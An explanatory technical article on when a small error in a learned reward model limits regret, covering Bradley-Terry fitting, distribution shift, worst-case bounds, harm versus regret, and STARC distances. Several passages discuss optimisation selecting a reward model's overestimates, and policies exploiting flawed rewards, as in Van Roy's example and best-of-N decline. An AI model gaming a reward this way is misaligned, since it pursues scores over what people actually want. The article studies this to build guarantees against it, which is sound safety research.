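# Safety guarantees for learned reward functions: when a small error ensures a small regret

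## Reward learning, regret and the gap between them

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which designers estimate a system's objective from human feedback instead of writing it down. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action the system could take in each situation. Further training then shifts the system towards actions that score well. The most familiar form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Researchers who work on safety guarantees for learned reward functions look for conditions under which a small error in the estimate can make the system only slightly worse at doing what people wanted.

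The true reward, $r^*$, expresses what people want from the system, but nobody observes it directly. Designers estimate it by fitting a reward model, $\hat r$, to feedback.

Training has two steps. First, people judge samples of output and designers fit $\hat r$ to the judgements. These are usually comparisons between two outputs, though *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also covers numerical feedback, such as human ratings and the scores of automatic verifiers. Second, an optimisation algorithm generates new output, scores it with $\hat r$ and adjusts the system to make high-scoring output more likely. Human judgement enters this step only through $\hat r$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation. Developers now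 combine RLHF with other stages, including one in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and supplies the reward. Learned rewards still matter for qualities that are hard to check this way, such as style.

### States, actions and the one-step case

The general setting is the Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) defines it as having six parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $r$, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Lambert uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target,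 and the transition function describes how the room heats and cools.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a sequence of states and actions, and the discounted return adds up the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less. The quality of the policy is its expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

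With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. A second formula for the return is often easier to use in proofs. Let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times, discounted by $\gamma$, that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$; Skalse calls this the occupancy measure. Then $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$. An error in the reward for one action therefore changes a policy's estimated return in proportion to how often the policy takes that action.

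Language models usually get a simpler treatment. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action. The process stops after one step, so there are no transitions and nothing to discount. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit. If $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, the expected return is

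$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r^*(x,a)\big]$$

The simplification works well for a single question and answer, because the response does not determine the next prompt. It works less well for a long conversation, and modelling an agent that takes many dependent steps requires the full Markov decision process.

A small invented case makes the definitions concrete. A shop uses an assistant to answer refund requests. Take one kind of request, so that the prompt plays no part, and suppose that the assistant can do three things:

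| Action | True reward | Share of the feedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | 1 | 90% |
| Refuse | 0.5 | 9.9% |
| Pay unchecked | 0 | 0.1% |

The right-hand column shows the data distribution, $D$, the distribution of situations and actions from which the feedback came. It is lopsided because the assistant that produced the samples already behaved sensibly most of the time and almost never paid without a check.

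### Fitting a reward to comparisons

To learn $r^*$ from comparisons, designers must assume something about how a person's choice depends on it. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $a$ to response $a'$ as

$$P(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

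When two actions have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. As the difference grows, the probability of preferring the action with the higher reward approaches 1. In the refund case, the rewards for asking for evidence and refusing differ by 0.5, so a judge who fits the model prefers asking 62% of the time. The same judge prefers asking, the best action, to paying unchecked, the worst, only 73% of the time. Individual labels are therefore noisy, and the reward differences have to be inferred from how often each action is preferred. For tasks with many steps, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the same model applied to pairs of partial trajectories, where the sum of the rewards along each trajectory replaces the single reward.

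Designers then choose the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, they look for the values that make the observed choices most probable. For $n$ comparisons, with $a_i^+$ the response that the judge chose and $a_i^-$ the one that lost, they minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, a_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i, a_i^-)\big)$$

A comparison that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence has little effect on the fit. When the model gets one badly wrong, training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, which narrows the mistaken gap between them and may reverse their order. With only two actions, if judges prefer the first in $k$ of $n$ comparisons, the fitted difference between their scores is $\log\big(k/(n-k)\big)$. For example, 622 out of 1,000 gives 0.498, close to the 0.5 that separates asking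 from refusing. In practice $r_\theta$ is a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single score. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which training changes only that last layer, so the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

No number of comparisons can reveal a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt, because it changes no difference between rewards and therefore no probability. Zhu and colleagues fix the constant by requiring the parameters to sum to zero. They also cap the size of the parameters. This keeps the fitted rewards finite when every comparison of a pair goes the same way, a case where the formula for two actions gives an infinite difference. Lee and colleagues instead subtract from each reward function its average over the data for the same prompt. The constant doesn't affect which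 response is best, but it does affect any direct comparison of the values of $\hat r$ and $r^*$, so the two functions need a common zero before anyone measures the gap between them.

### Two ways of being wrong

The reward error measures that gap where the data are:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a) \sim D}\big[\,|\hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)|\,\big]$$

For the refund assistant, this is 0.9 times the size of the mistake about asking, plus 0.099 times the size of the mistake about refusing, plus 0.001 times the size of the mistake about paying unchecked. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) instead use the average squared gap under the policy that generated the responses, which they consider arguably the most common choice in the literature. The square root of that average is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so a limit on their measure also limits $\varepsilon$,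 but a limit on $\varepsilon$ may not limit their measure.

Regret measures the consequence. It is the best achievable true return minus the true return of the policy in question. On its own the number means little, because the unit of reward is arbitrary: as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten and leaves the best policy where it was. Dividing by the best return removes that problem and creates another. If the shop added 9 to all three rewards, the regret of always refusing would fall from 50% of the best return to 5%, although nothing about refunds had changed. Normalised regret avoids both difficulties by dividing by the distance between the best return and the worst:

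$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

This ratio lies between 0 and 1. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) scales regret by the same range in its study of distances between reward functions. The ratio is undefined if every policy earns the same return, but then regret is zero whichever policy is chosen.

In the refund case, the best return is 1 and the worst is 0, so regret and normalised regret are equal. Always asking for evidence has a regret of 0, always refusing has 0.5, and always paying without checking has 1. An assistant that reproduced the mixture in the data would have a return of 0.9495 and therefore a regret of about 0.05.

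### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

Statistical learning theory explains why a fitted function can work on examples outside its training set. If the training examples are independent draws from $D$ and the class of functions is not too rich for the sample size, then with high probability the average error on new draws from $D$ is close to the average error on the training set. Evaluation on a held-out test set also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. This assumption is often reasonable for handwriting recognition, because reading a letter does not change the letters that people write next.

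The second step of reward learning breaks the condition on purpose. Its whole point is to find a policy that acts differently from the one that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues make this objection to judging a reward model by its test accuracy: optimising the reward necessarily shifts the distribution, and the learned function may no longer match the true one after the shift. In the one-step case the mismatch is visible in the algebra. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the return that the reward model predicts for a policy. Then

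$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)\big]$$

This average is over the actions of $\pi$, while $\varepsilon$ is an average over the actions in the data. The coverage coefficient links the two. It measures how heavily the policy favours actions that are rare in the data.

The shift also depends on the reward model's errors, unlike a change in the weather, which alters a camera's pictures regardless of the weaknesses in the software that processes them. An optimiser searches for high values of $\hat r$, and a value can be high because the action is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the search tends to select overestimates.

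Van Roy gives an example in which a reward error in one state leads to the worst possible policy. The system moves through three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate goal with reward −1, and a final goal with a large reward $M$. In each state it can move on or stay, but leaving the common state takes a long time on average. The best policy keeps moving and accepts the −1 on the way to $M$. Suppose the reward model is correct except at the intermediate goal, to which it assigns $M/20$, the sort of partial credit that a person might well give to a useful step. If $M$ is large enough and the wait long enough, the policy that maximises this reward model stays at the intermediate goal, because $M/20$ at every step gives a higher average than $M$ once in a long cycle. Its true average reward is −1. Data from the best policy would contain few visits to the intermediate goal, so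 an error averaged over those data would give the mistake little weight.

A milder effect occurs with real models. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers from a language model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, accuracy at first improved as $N$ grew and then declined, even though the selected answers had high scores. Increasing $N$ strengthened the selection without changing either model. The reward model's average error on the language model's answers before selection was therefore the same at every $N$, so measuring it could not have shown where accuracy would start to decline.

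### Why some researchers want more than tests

Developers also test reward models without the theory, by training a policy against the reward model and seeing how the policy behaves. This catches many failures, but Skalse and colleagues object that it is expensive and that a bad result does not show whether the reward model or the optimiser was at fault. A good result covers only the situations the testers tried and the optimiser they ran.

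In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a 2025 series of posts, Joar Skalse writes that he does not think purely empirical methods can give acceptable assurance for very powerful AI systems. He wants quantitative guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions, which an outsider can audit one at a time. A limit on regret could be one such guarantee. He also expects learned rewards to stay important, because a system that maximises reward, unlike one that imitates people, is not tied to what people already know how to do.

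This is a case for a research programme that has yet to show that useful guarantees are achievable for large models. Skalse acknowledges that any method of learning rewards depends on assumptions about human psychology that will not be exactly right, and that a guarantee about the reward function leaves open whether the trained system has adopted that reward as its goal. Researchers can pursue proofs without giving up on tests. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for both stress tests of AI agents and proofs that they cannot exploit their rewards.

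## Stating the guarantee and how strict it is

A safety guarantee for a learned reward is a conditional statement: it assumes a limit on the reward error and derives a limit on the regret. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the optimiser returns after training against $\hat r$. The guarantee then has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\big[\,|\hat r(x,a)-r^*(x,a)|\,\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\big[\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\le B\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

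The regret limit $B$ is the largest normalised regret that the guarantee allows. The confidence parameter $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky sample.

Nobody observes $r^*$, so designers have to infer a reward model's error from a finite sample of labels, which can mislead them. If they knew the exact error of a fixed reward model and could compute its best policy exactly, nothing would be random and $\delta$ would be zero. A proof can therefore have two parts. The first shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the labels lead to a reward model with error at most $\varepsilon$. The second involves no chance and shows that such a model leads to regret of at most $B$. Lee and colleagues work this way, using squared error instead of absolute error.

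With $\delta = 0.05$, if many teams each collected fresh labels and trained a policy, about one team in twenty could end up with regret above $B$, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far above. The 5% is a share of the teams, not the share of bad answers that any one policy gives.

### What the numbers do

The guarantee is stronger when $B$ or $\delta$ is smaller. It is also stronger when the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is larger, because $\varepsilon$ limits the error a reward model can have for the guarantee to apply. A theorem that requires an error below 0.001 covers fewer reward models than one that accepts 0.01, and designers need more or better labels before they can use it. The guarantee is useless at $B = 1$, because no policy's normalised regret exceeds 1, and at $\varepsilon = 0$, because designers with a finite set of noisy labels cannot expect to reach zero error.

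The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also measured in units of reward, while normalised regret has no unit. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its model of the world, gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are $2\beta$ and 0. The model assigns both a reward of $\beta$, so the error is $\beta$ whatever the data distribution. An optimiser that breaks this tie the wrong way has a regret of $2\beta$. This is also the gap between the best and worst returns, so the normalised regret is 1 however small $\beta$ is. A guarantee about normalised regret therefore has to set $\varepsilon$ in proportion to the range of true returns.

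A conditional theorem leaves open whether its condition holds. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) defends the use of such a theorem, which assumes a near-optimal search without claiming that any particular algorithm achieves one. The theorem gives the exact amount by which each error weakens the result, so a better search immediately tightens the guarantee. Likewise, a formula for $B$ in terms of $\varepsilon$ lets designers calculate how much another round of labelling would improve the guarantee.

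### Every reward model, or the one that training returns

Two theorems with the same $\varepsilon$, $B$ and $\delta$ can still differ greatly in strength, depending on what they cover. One difference is whether the guarantee holds for every reward model within the tolerance. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) takes the reward model as given, and its only assumption about the model's accuracy is a limit on the model's error under the reference policy, the policy before optimisation. This kind of result is convenient for a developer who gets a reward model from someone else, because it does not depend on how the model was trained.

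The drawback is that the guarantee must hold for even the most damaging model in the set. In the refund case, a model could score asking and refusing correctly but give paying unchecked a score of 1.1 instead of 0. Its error would be only 0.0011, because paying unchecked makes up 0.1% of the data, but the policy that maximises its score would always pay unchecked. A guarantee that covers every model with an error of up to 0.0011 therefore cannot offer a $B$ below 1.

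Alternatively, the guarantee can cover only the model that a named fitting method returns. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which this choice makes a decisive difference. It has two equally common prompts and two actions, and the largest possible reward is 1. The better action earns 0.875 on the easy prompt and 0.125 on the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.75 and 0 respectively. Three quarters of the data on the easy prompt show the worse action, and three quarters on the hard prompt show the better one. The worse action therefore has a higher average reward in the data, 0.5625 against 0.3125.

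The learner must choose between two candidate functions. One consists of these misleading averages, and the other has the correct difference between the actions but ignores the difference between the prompts. Regression on the reward values picks the misleading averages with probability above 99.9% once the sample contains 100 prompts, and the resulting policy is the worst one available. Regression on the difference between two answers to the same prompt picks the correct function as soon as one sampled prompt comes with both actions. The same guarantee therefore holds for the second method but not the first, although the data and the candidates are identical. Such a guarantee lapses when developers change the fitting method.

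### Which environments, and compared with what

In the one-step case the environment is the distribution of prompts, and in longer tasks it also includes the transition function. A guarantee for one environment may fail after deployment, for instance if the shop opens in a country where customers make different requests. A stricter guarantee covers a whole family of environments. The paper on network controllers searches such a family for the scenario in which a trained controller has the most regret. Its theorem limits how far the regret found by the search can fall below the true maximum. If the search finds a regret of 0.10 and its errors add up to at most 0.02, no environment in the family can produce a regret above 0.12, but environments outside the family might.

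A theorem may also use a comparator policy weaker than the best achievable one, often one that the data cover well. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, compare their agent with the best of its mentors. In the refund case, an assistant that only matches the mixture of actions in the data has no regret against that mixture, even though it falls short of the optimum. Zero regret would guarantee very little if the comparator often paid refunds without checking them.

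### The case for the worst case, and against it

A worst-case guarantee holds for every reward model within $\varepsilon$, or for every true reward in some class. The main argument for it is that designers do not know which errors their reward model contains, and with a worst-case guarantee they do not have to guess. A second argument is that the optimiser tends to select overestimates.

There is also evidence that the worst case is more than a by-product of clumsy proofs. Lee and colleagues show that for every learning method, including methods that fit no reward function, some true reward makes the expected regret at least

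$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\,m}+R\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log_2|\mathcal F|}{N}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions, $N$ is the number of observations, $m$ is the average squared error of the best candidate, and $C$ is an upper bound on the coverage coefficient. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The damaging reward depends on the method. No single reward is damaging for every method, because a method that always returned the best policy for that reward would have no regret.

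The theorem requires $m \le R^2/(32C)$ and $N \ge C\log_2|\mathcal F|$, and under those conditions the expression never exceeds about 2.5% of $R$. The theorem shows that worst-case regret must grow with $C$ and $m$ in this way, but not that this growth leads to disaster.

The standard objection is that trained networks rarely behave as badly as the worst case allows. The bad refund model was exactly right about two actions and absurdly wrong about the third. But a network computes all its scores from the same parameters, so one that has learned to score asking for evidence highly will probably give a low score to paying without it. A theorem that must cover models no training run would produce may require far more data than developers need. The hard cases in the lower bound are artificial too, since Lee and colleagues chose the prompts, candidates and rewards to make learning difficult.

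This objection is a good reason not to read a failed worst-case guarantee as a forecast. If some model within $\varepsilon$ leads to high regret, that shows only that an error bound of $\varepsilon$ doesn't rule out the failure. Turning the objection into a guarantee would require stating which errors training produces and checking that this description still holds under strong optimisation. The decline in accuracy that Huang and colleagues found in best-of-N sampling is a reason for caution, because it occurred with ordinary trained models and no adversary.

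### Low regret and rare harm

Suppose an assistant handles every request perfectly except one in 10,000, where it does the worst thing possible. If the gap between the best and worst reward is the same for every request, the normalised regret is 0.0001. A service with a million requests a day would still fail this badly about 100 times a day.

A regret limit does restrict how often such failures happen. Under the same assumption, the share of requests that lose at least a fraction $h$ of the range is at most $B/h$. With $B = 0.01$, at most 1% of requests can end in total failure and at most 2% can lose half the range or more. Using this bound to keep total failures below one in a billion would require $B$ to be below one in a billion.

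Equal reward ranges imply a judgement about how bad the failure is. If ordinary requests have rewards between 0 and 1 and the rare request has a worst reward of −10,000, the same assistant has a normalised regret of about 0.5, so the disaster shows up clearly. With a worst reward of −1,000,000, however, an assistant that avoids the disaster but fails completely on every ordinary request has a normalised regret of only about 0.01. Comparisons are also a poor way to learn such extreme rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers the safe action 99.995% of the time when the rewards differ by 10, so a few thousand labels would hardly distinguish that difference from one of 10,000.

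If losses are unbounded, the range is infinite and normalised regret has no meaning. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) uses ordinary regret for such a case. In each round, an agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. Any algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The paper's algorithm learns only where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic (roughly, on inputs that are not too unfamiliar). Regret can therefore be a cautious measure when losses are unbounded, but many proofs assume bounded rewards, which remove that effect.

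*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) proves that, in one control problem, neither low regret nor a low worst-case peak implies the other. A controller tries to keep a number $x_t$ near zero as it evolves according to $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t$. The controller chooses $u_t$, an adversary chooses a disturbance $w_t$ of size at most 1, and $a$ is an unknown constant between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The peak is the largest size $x_t$ reaches, and the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is $1+\Delta$. The controller that achieves this tracks which values of $a$ fit the observations and acts as if $a$ were the midpoint of those values.

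Suppose this controller also adds deliberate jolts at steps 16, 32, 64 and so on, doubling each time, with each jolt larger than the last. A mistake is any step at which $x_t$ exceeds a threshold slightly above 1. A controller that knew $a$ would make no mistakes. Once this controller has learned $a$, each jolt causes at most three mistakes, so the regret grows only with the logarithm of time, while the peak grows without limit.

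The peak-optimal controller can in turn have high regret when the cost of each step is the size of $x_t$. Let $\Delta = 4$ and $a = 1$, and let a single disturbance move the number to 0.2. The controller's estimate of $a$ is 0, so it does nothing. The number stays at 0.2, which leaves every value of $a$ possible, so the controller never corrects itself. Regret grows by 0.2 at every step, although the guaranteed peak of 5 still holds. Ho also shows that both directions hold when this cost applies throughout.

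Ho's regret builds up while a controller learns against an adversary, whereas $\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)$ is the expected loss of a finished policy, so the theorem does not transfer directly. The reason behind it, that an average can stay small despite a rare large loss, still applies. The refund case also has a counterpart to the other direction, since an assistant that refuses everyone never pays a false claim but has a regret of 0.5.

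Under extra assumptions, a limit on regret can yield a limit on harm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count a person as harmed when the chosen action turns out worse for that person than a reference action would have. In their two-stage example with four patients, surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, with a harm rate of one half. Medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

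Their return subtracts a penalty for harm, and their theorem uses a margin condition, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than the next best. Let $g(x)$ be the difference in long-run return between those two actions in state $x$. The condition is that $\Pr(0 < g(x) < t) \le K t^{\alpha}$ for every $t > 0$. Let $q$ be the limit on regret multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes it a loss per step. The proof splits the policy's mistakes in two. Mistakes in states where the gap is at most $t$ have a probability of at most $K t^{\alpha}$. Elsewhere each mistake costs more than $t$, so their probability is at most $q/t$. Choosing $t = q^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ gives

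$$\Pr(\text{mistake}) \le (K+1)\,q^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \text{excess harm} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,(K+1)\,q^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

With $K = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and $q = 0.0001$, the policy may still choose wrongly 2% of the time. With $\alpha = 3$, this rate falls to 0.2%. Harm therefore shrinks more slowly than regret, and much more slowly when near-ties are common.

The bound limits only excess harm, meaning harm beyond what the optimal policy causes, so it does not cap total harm. The proof also applies the margin condition to the states that the learned policy visits, which designers cannot know before training. Measuring harm requires an assumption about how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment, which nobody observes. Under one such assumption, Li and colleagues estimated that a penalty of 5 lowered the harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081 and the outcome score from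 6.063 to 5.112 on a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients.

Other researchers define safety separately from regret. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats performance below a set threshold as catastrophic. The threshold doesn't depend on the best policy, but performance is still an expected value, so a policy can meet the threshold and still cause rare disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen prove both a regret bound and a safety result for an agent that hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls too low. They classify the regret bound as a capability result. The safety result covers events that a short computer program can recognise. The agent's own policy never causes such an event before a mentor has, so if a mentor causes one by mistake, the agent is no longer guaranteed to avoid that kind of event.

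## Choosing how to measure the error of a reward model

The Euclidean, or $L_2$, distance between a reward model and the true reward is a poor guide to regret. It treats each function as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of their squared differences. In the refund case the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. A reward model that multiplies all three by 100 is at a distance of about 111, yet it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, so optimising it causes no regret. If the true rewards are instead 0.01, 0.005 and 0, and the reward model returns the negative of each, the distance is only 0.022, but the ranking is reversed and the policy that maximises this model pays every claim unchecked. Skalse and colleagues use the same two problems to motivate *STARC*. The reward error $\varepsilon$, which averages the gap over the data distribution, has both problems.

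A more useful measure would be zero whenever two reward functions rank all policies identically, and would otherwise grow with the regret from optimising one instead of the other. Building such a measure requires knowing which changes to a reward function don't change how it ranks policies.

### Changes that do not affect the ranking

From here on, the reward $r(s,a,s')$ may also depend on the next state. Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive constant.

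Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward to

$$r_2(s,a,s') = r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory these additions cancel, because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy starts from the same distribution of states, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant $k$ to every reward is a special case, with $\Phi = -k/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. In the one-step case nothing follows the response, so shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt.

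Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced another harmless change, which they call $S'$-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[r_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[r_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

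For example, if an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success has the same effect on expected return as a reward of 0.5 for trying. Redistribution can also give an impossible transition any reward.

Skalse gives a theorem showing that the list is complete. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution turns one into the other. Agreeing only on the best policy is a weaker condition. A reward model that swapped the rewards for refusing a claim and paying it without checking would still rank asking for evidence highest, but an optimiser that didn't reach the best policy could end up paying false claims.

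### Building a STARC metric

STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. A STARC metric strips out the harmless differences and measures what is left.

Consider a room that is either cold or warm. At each step a controller can wait, which leaves the room as it is, or press a switch, which changes the room's state half the time and otherwise does nothing. The discount rate is 0.5, and the room is equally likely to start cold or warm. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends with the room warm. Suppose there are two reward models:

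- The change model gives 1 when the room turns warm, −1 when it turns cold and 0 otherwise.
- The energy model gives the true reward plus an extra 1 for waiting in a cold room, perhaps because the judges liked low heating bills.

The energy model is closer to the true reward than the change model is, with a plain $L_2$ distance of 1 rather than 1.73 over the six possible transitions.

The first step, canonicalisation, removes shaping and redistribution. One way to do it is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$ and compute

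$$c(r)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$, with $r$ itself as the reward. Skalse and colleagues call this value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. The average over next states removes redistribution, and the two value terms absorb any shaping. The result is the gain from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start.

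Let $\pi$ be the policy that always waits. Under the true reward, a cold room has a value of 0 and a warm one $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Pressing the switch in a cold room gives an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected next value of 1, so its entry is $0.5 - 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. The entry for pressing it in a warm room is $0.5 - 2 + 0.5 \times 1 = -1$. Waiting has an entry of 0 in either room.

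The next step, normalisation, removes the scale by dividing the entries by their $L_2$ length. If all the entries are zero, they stay as they are. The last step takes half the $L_2$ distance between the two results, so that the answer lies between 0 and 1.

| Reward function | Switch when cold | Switch when warm | After normalisation | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0 |
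| Change model | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0 |
| Energy model | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.71, −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Negative of the true reward | −1 | 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 1 |

The order has reversed. The change model is equivalent to the true reward, whereas the energy model is far from it. The policy that maximises the energy model always waits, which earns a true return of 1. The best possible return is 5/3 and the worst is 1/3, so the policy's normalised regret is 0.5.

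STARC is a family of metrics because each step allows a choice. The canonicalisation can be any linear function that removes shaping and redistribution and nothing else, and many norms and distances can be used after it. An alternative to VAL is to choose the reward function with the smallest norm among all those that differ from the original only by shaping and redistribution. This gives tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation for their experiments.

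### Soundness and completeness

A distance $d$ is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. Formally, there must be a constant $U$ such that for all reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$, and all policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(r_1,r_2)$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two reward functions. Let $r_1$ be the true reward $r^*$, $r_2$ the reward model $\hat r$, $\pi_1$ the best policy under the true reward, and $\pi_2$ the policy that maximises return under the reward model. The inequality then becomes $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_2) \le U\,d(r^*,\hat r)$, which is the kind of guarantee designers want. The original inequality also covers an optimiser that starts from any policy and moves to another whose return under the reward model is at least as high.

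Completeness is the converse. There must be a constant $L > 0$ such that, for any two reward functions, some policy $\pi_2$ scores at least as high as some policy $\pi_1$ under $r_2$, while moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at least this much under $r_1$:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(r_1,r_2)$$

The definition also requires the distance between two reward functions to be zero if all policies are equally good under each of them. If a distance is complete, a large value always means there is a real risk of high regret for some pair of policies.

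Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The constants depend on the environment but not on the reward functions. For the room, the steps of their soundness proof give an explicit bound. If two normalised functions are at distance $d$, no entry differs by more than $2d$. The discount weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$, so no policy's return differs by more than $4d$. Switching from one policy to another can lose at most $8d$, because the error can affect both policies' returns. Undoing the normalisation multiplies this by $\sqrt2$, and dividing by the range of true returns, 4/3, gives a regret of at most about $8.5d$. A distance of 0.01 therefore limits regret to 0.085, but the bound is not useful once $d$ exceeds about 0.12. For the energy model, it would allow a regret of 6, when the actual figure is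 0.5.

Because both properties concern all pairs of policies, the distance can be positive even when the best policy is unaffected. For example, reducing the energy model's bonus for waiting in a cold room from 1 to 0.4 lowers its distance from the true reward to 0.16. The model's best policy is then the same as the true reward's, which is to press the switch when the room is cold and wait when it is warm. But the model still ranks always waiting above always pressing the switch, although the two policies have the same true reward. An optimiser that stops before finding the model's best policy could therefore still switch to a worse policy. STARC is stricter than necessary for a developer who can compute the exact optimum.

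Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Let $W$ be the largest normalised loss that two reward functions allow. If $d_1$ is complete, then $L_1 d_1 \le W$, and if $d_2$ is sound, then $W \le U_2 d_2$. Together these give $d_1 \le (U_2/L_1)\,d_2$, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics. That is true of the guarantees possible in principle, but constant factors matter in practice. In their experiment, normalised metrics built on VAL had correlations with regret ranging from 0.707 to 0.873, depending on the norms.

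### Two earlier distances

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed an earlier distance called EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. It removes shaping by computing

$$r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

with the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ drawn independently from fixed distributions. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two results and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ignores scale. EPIC makes no use of the transition function, so it does not remove $S'$-redistribution.

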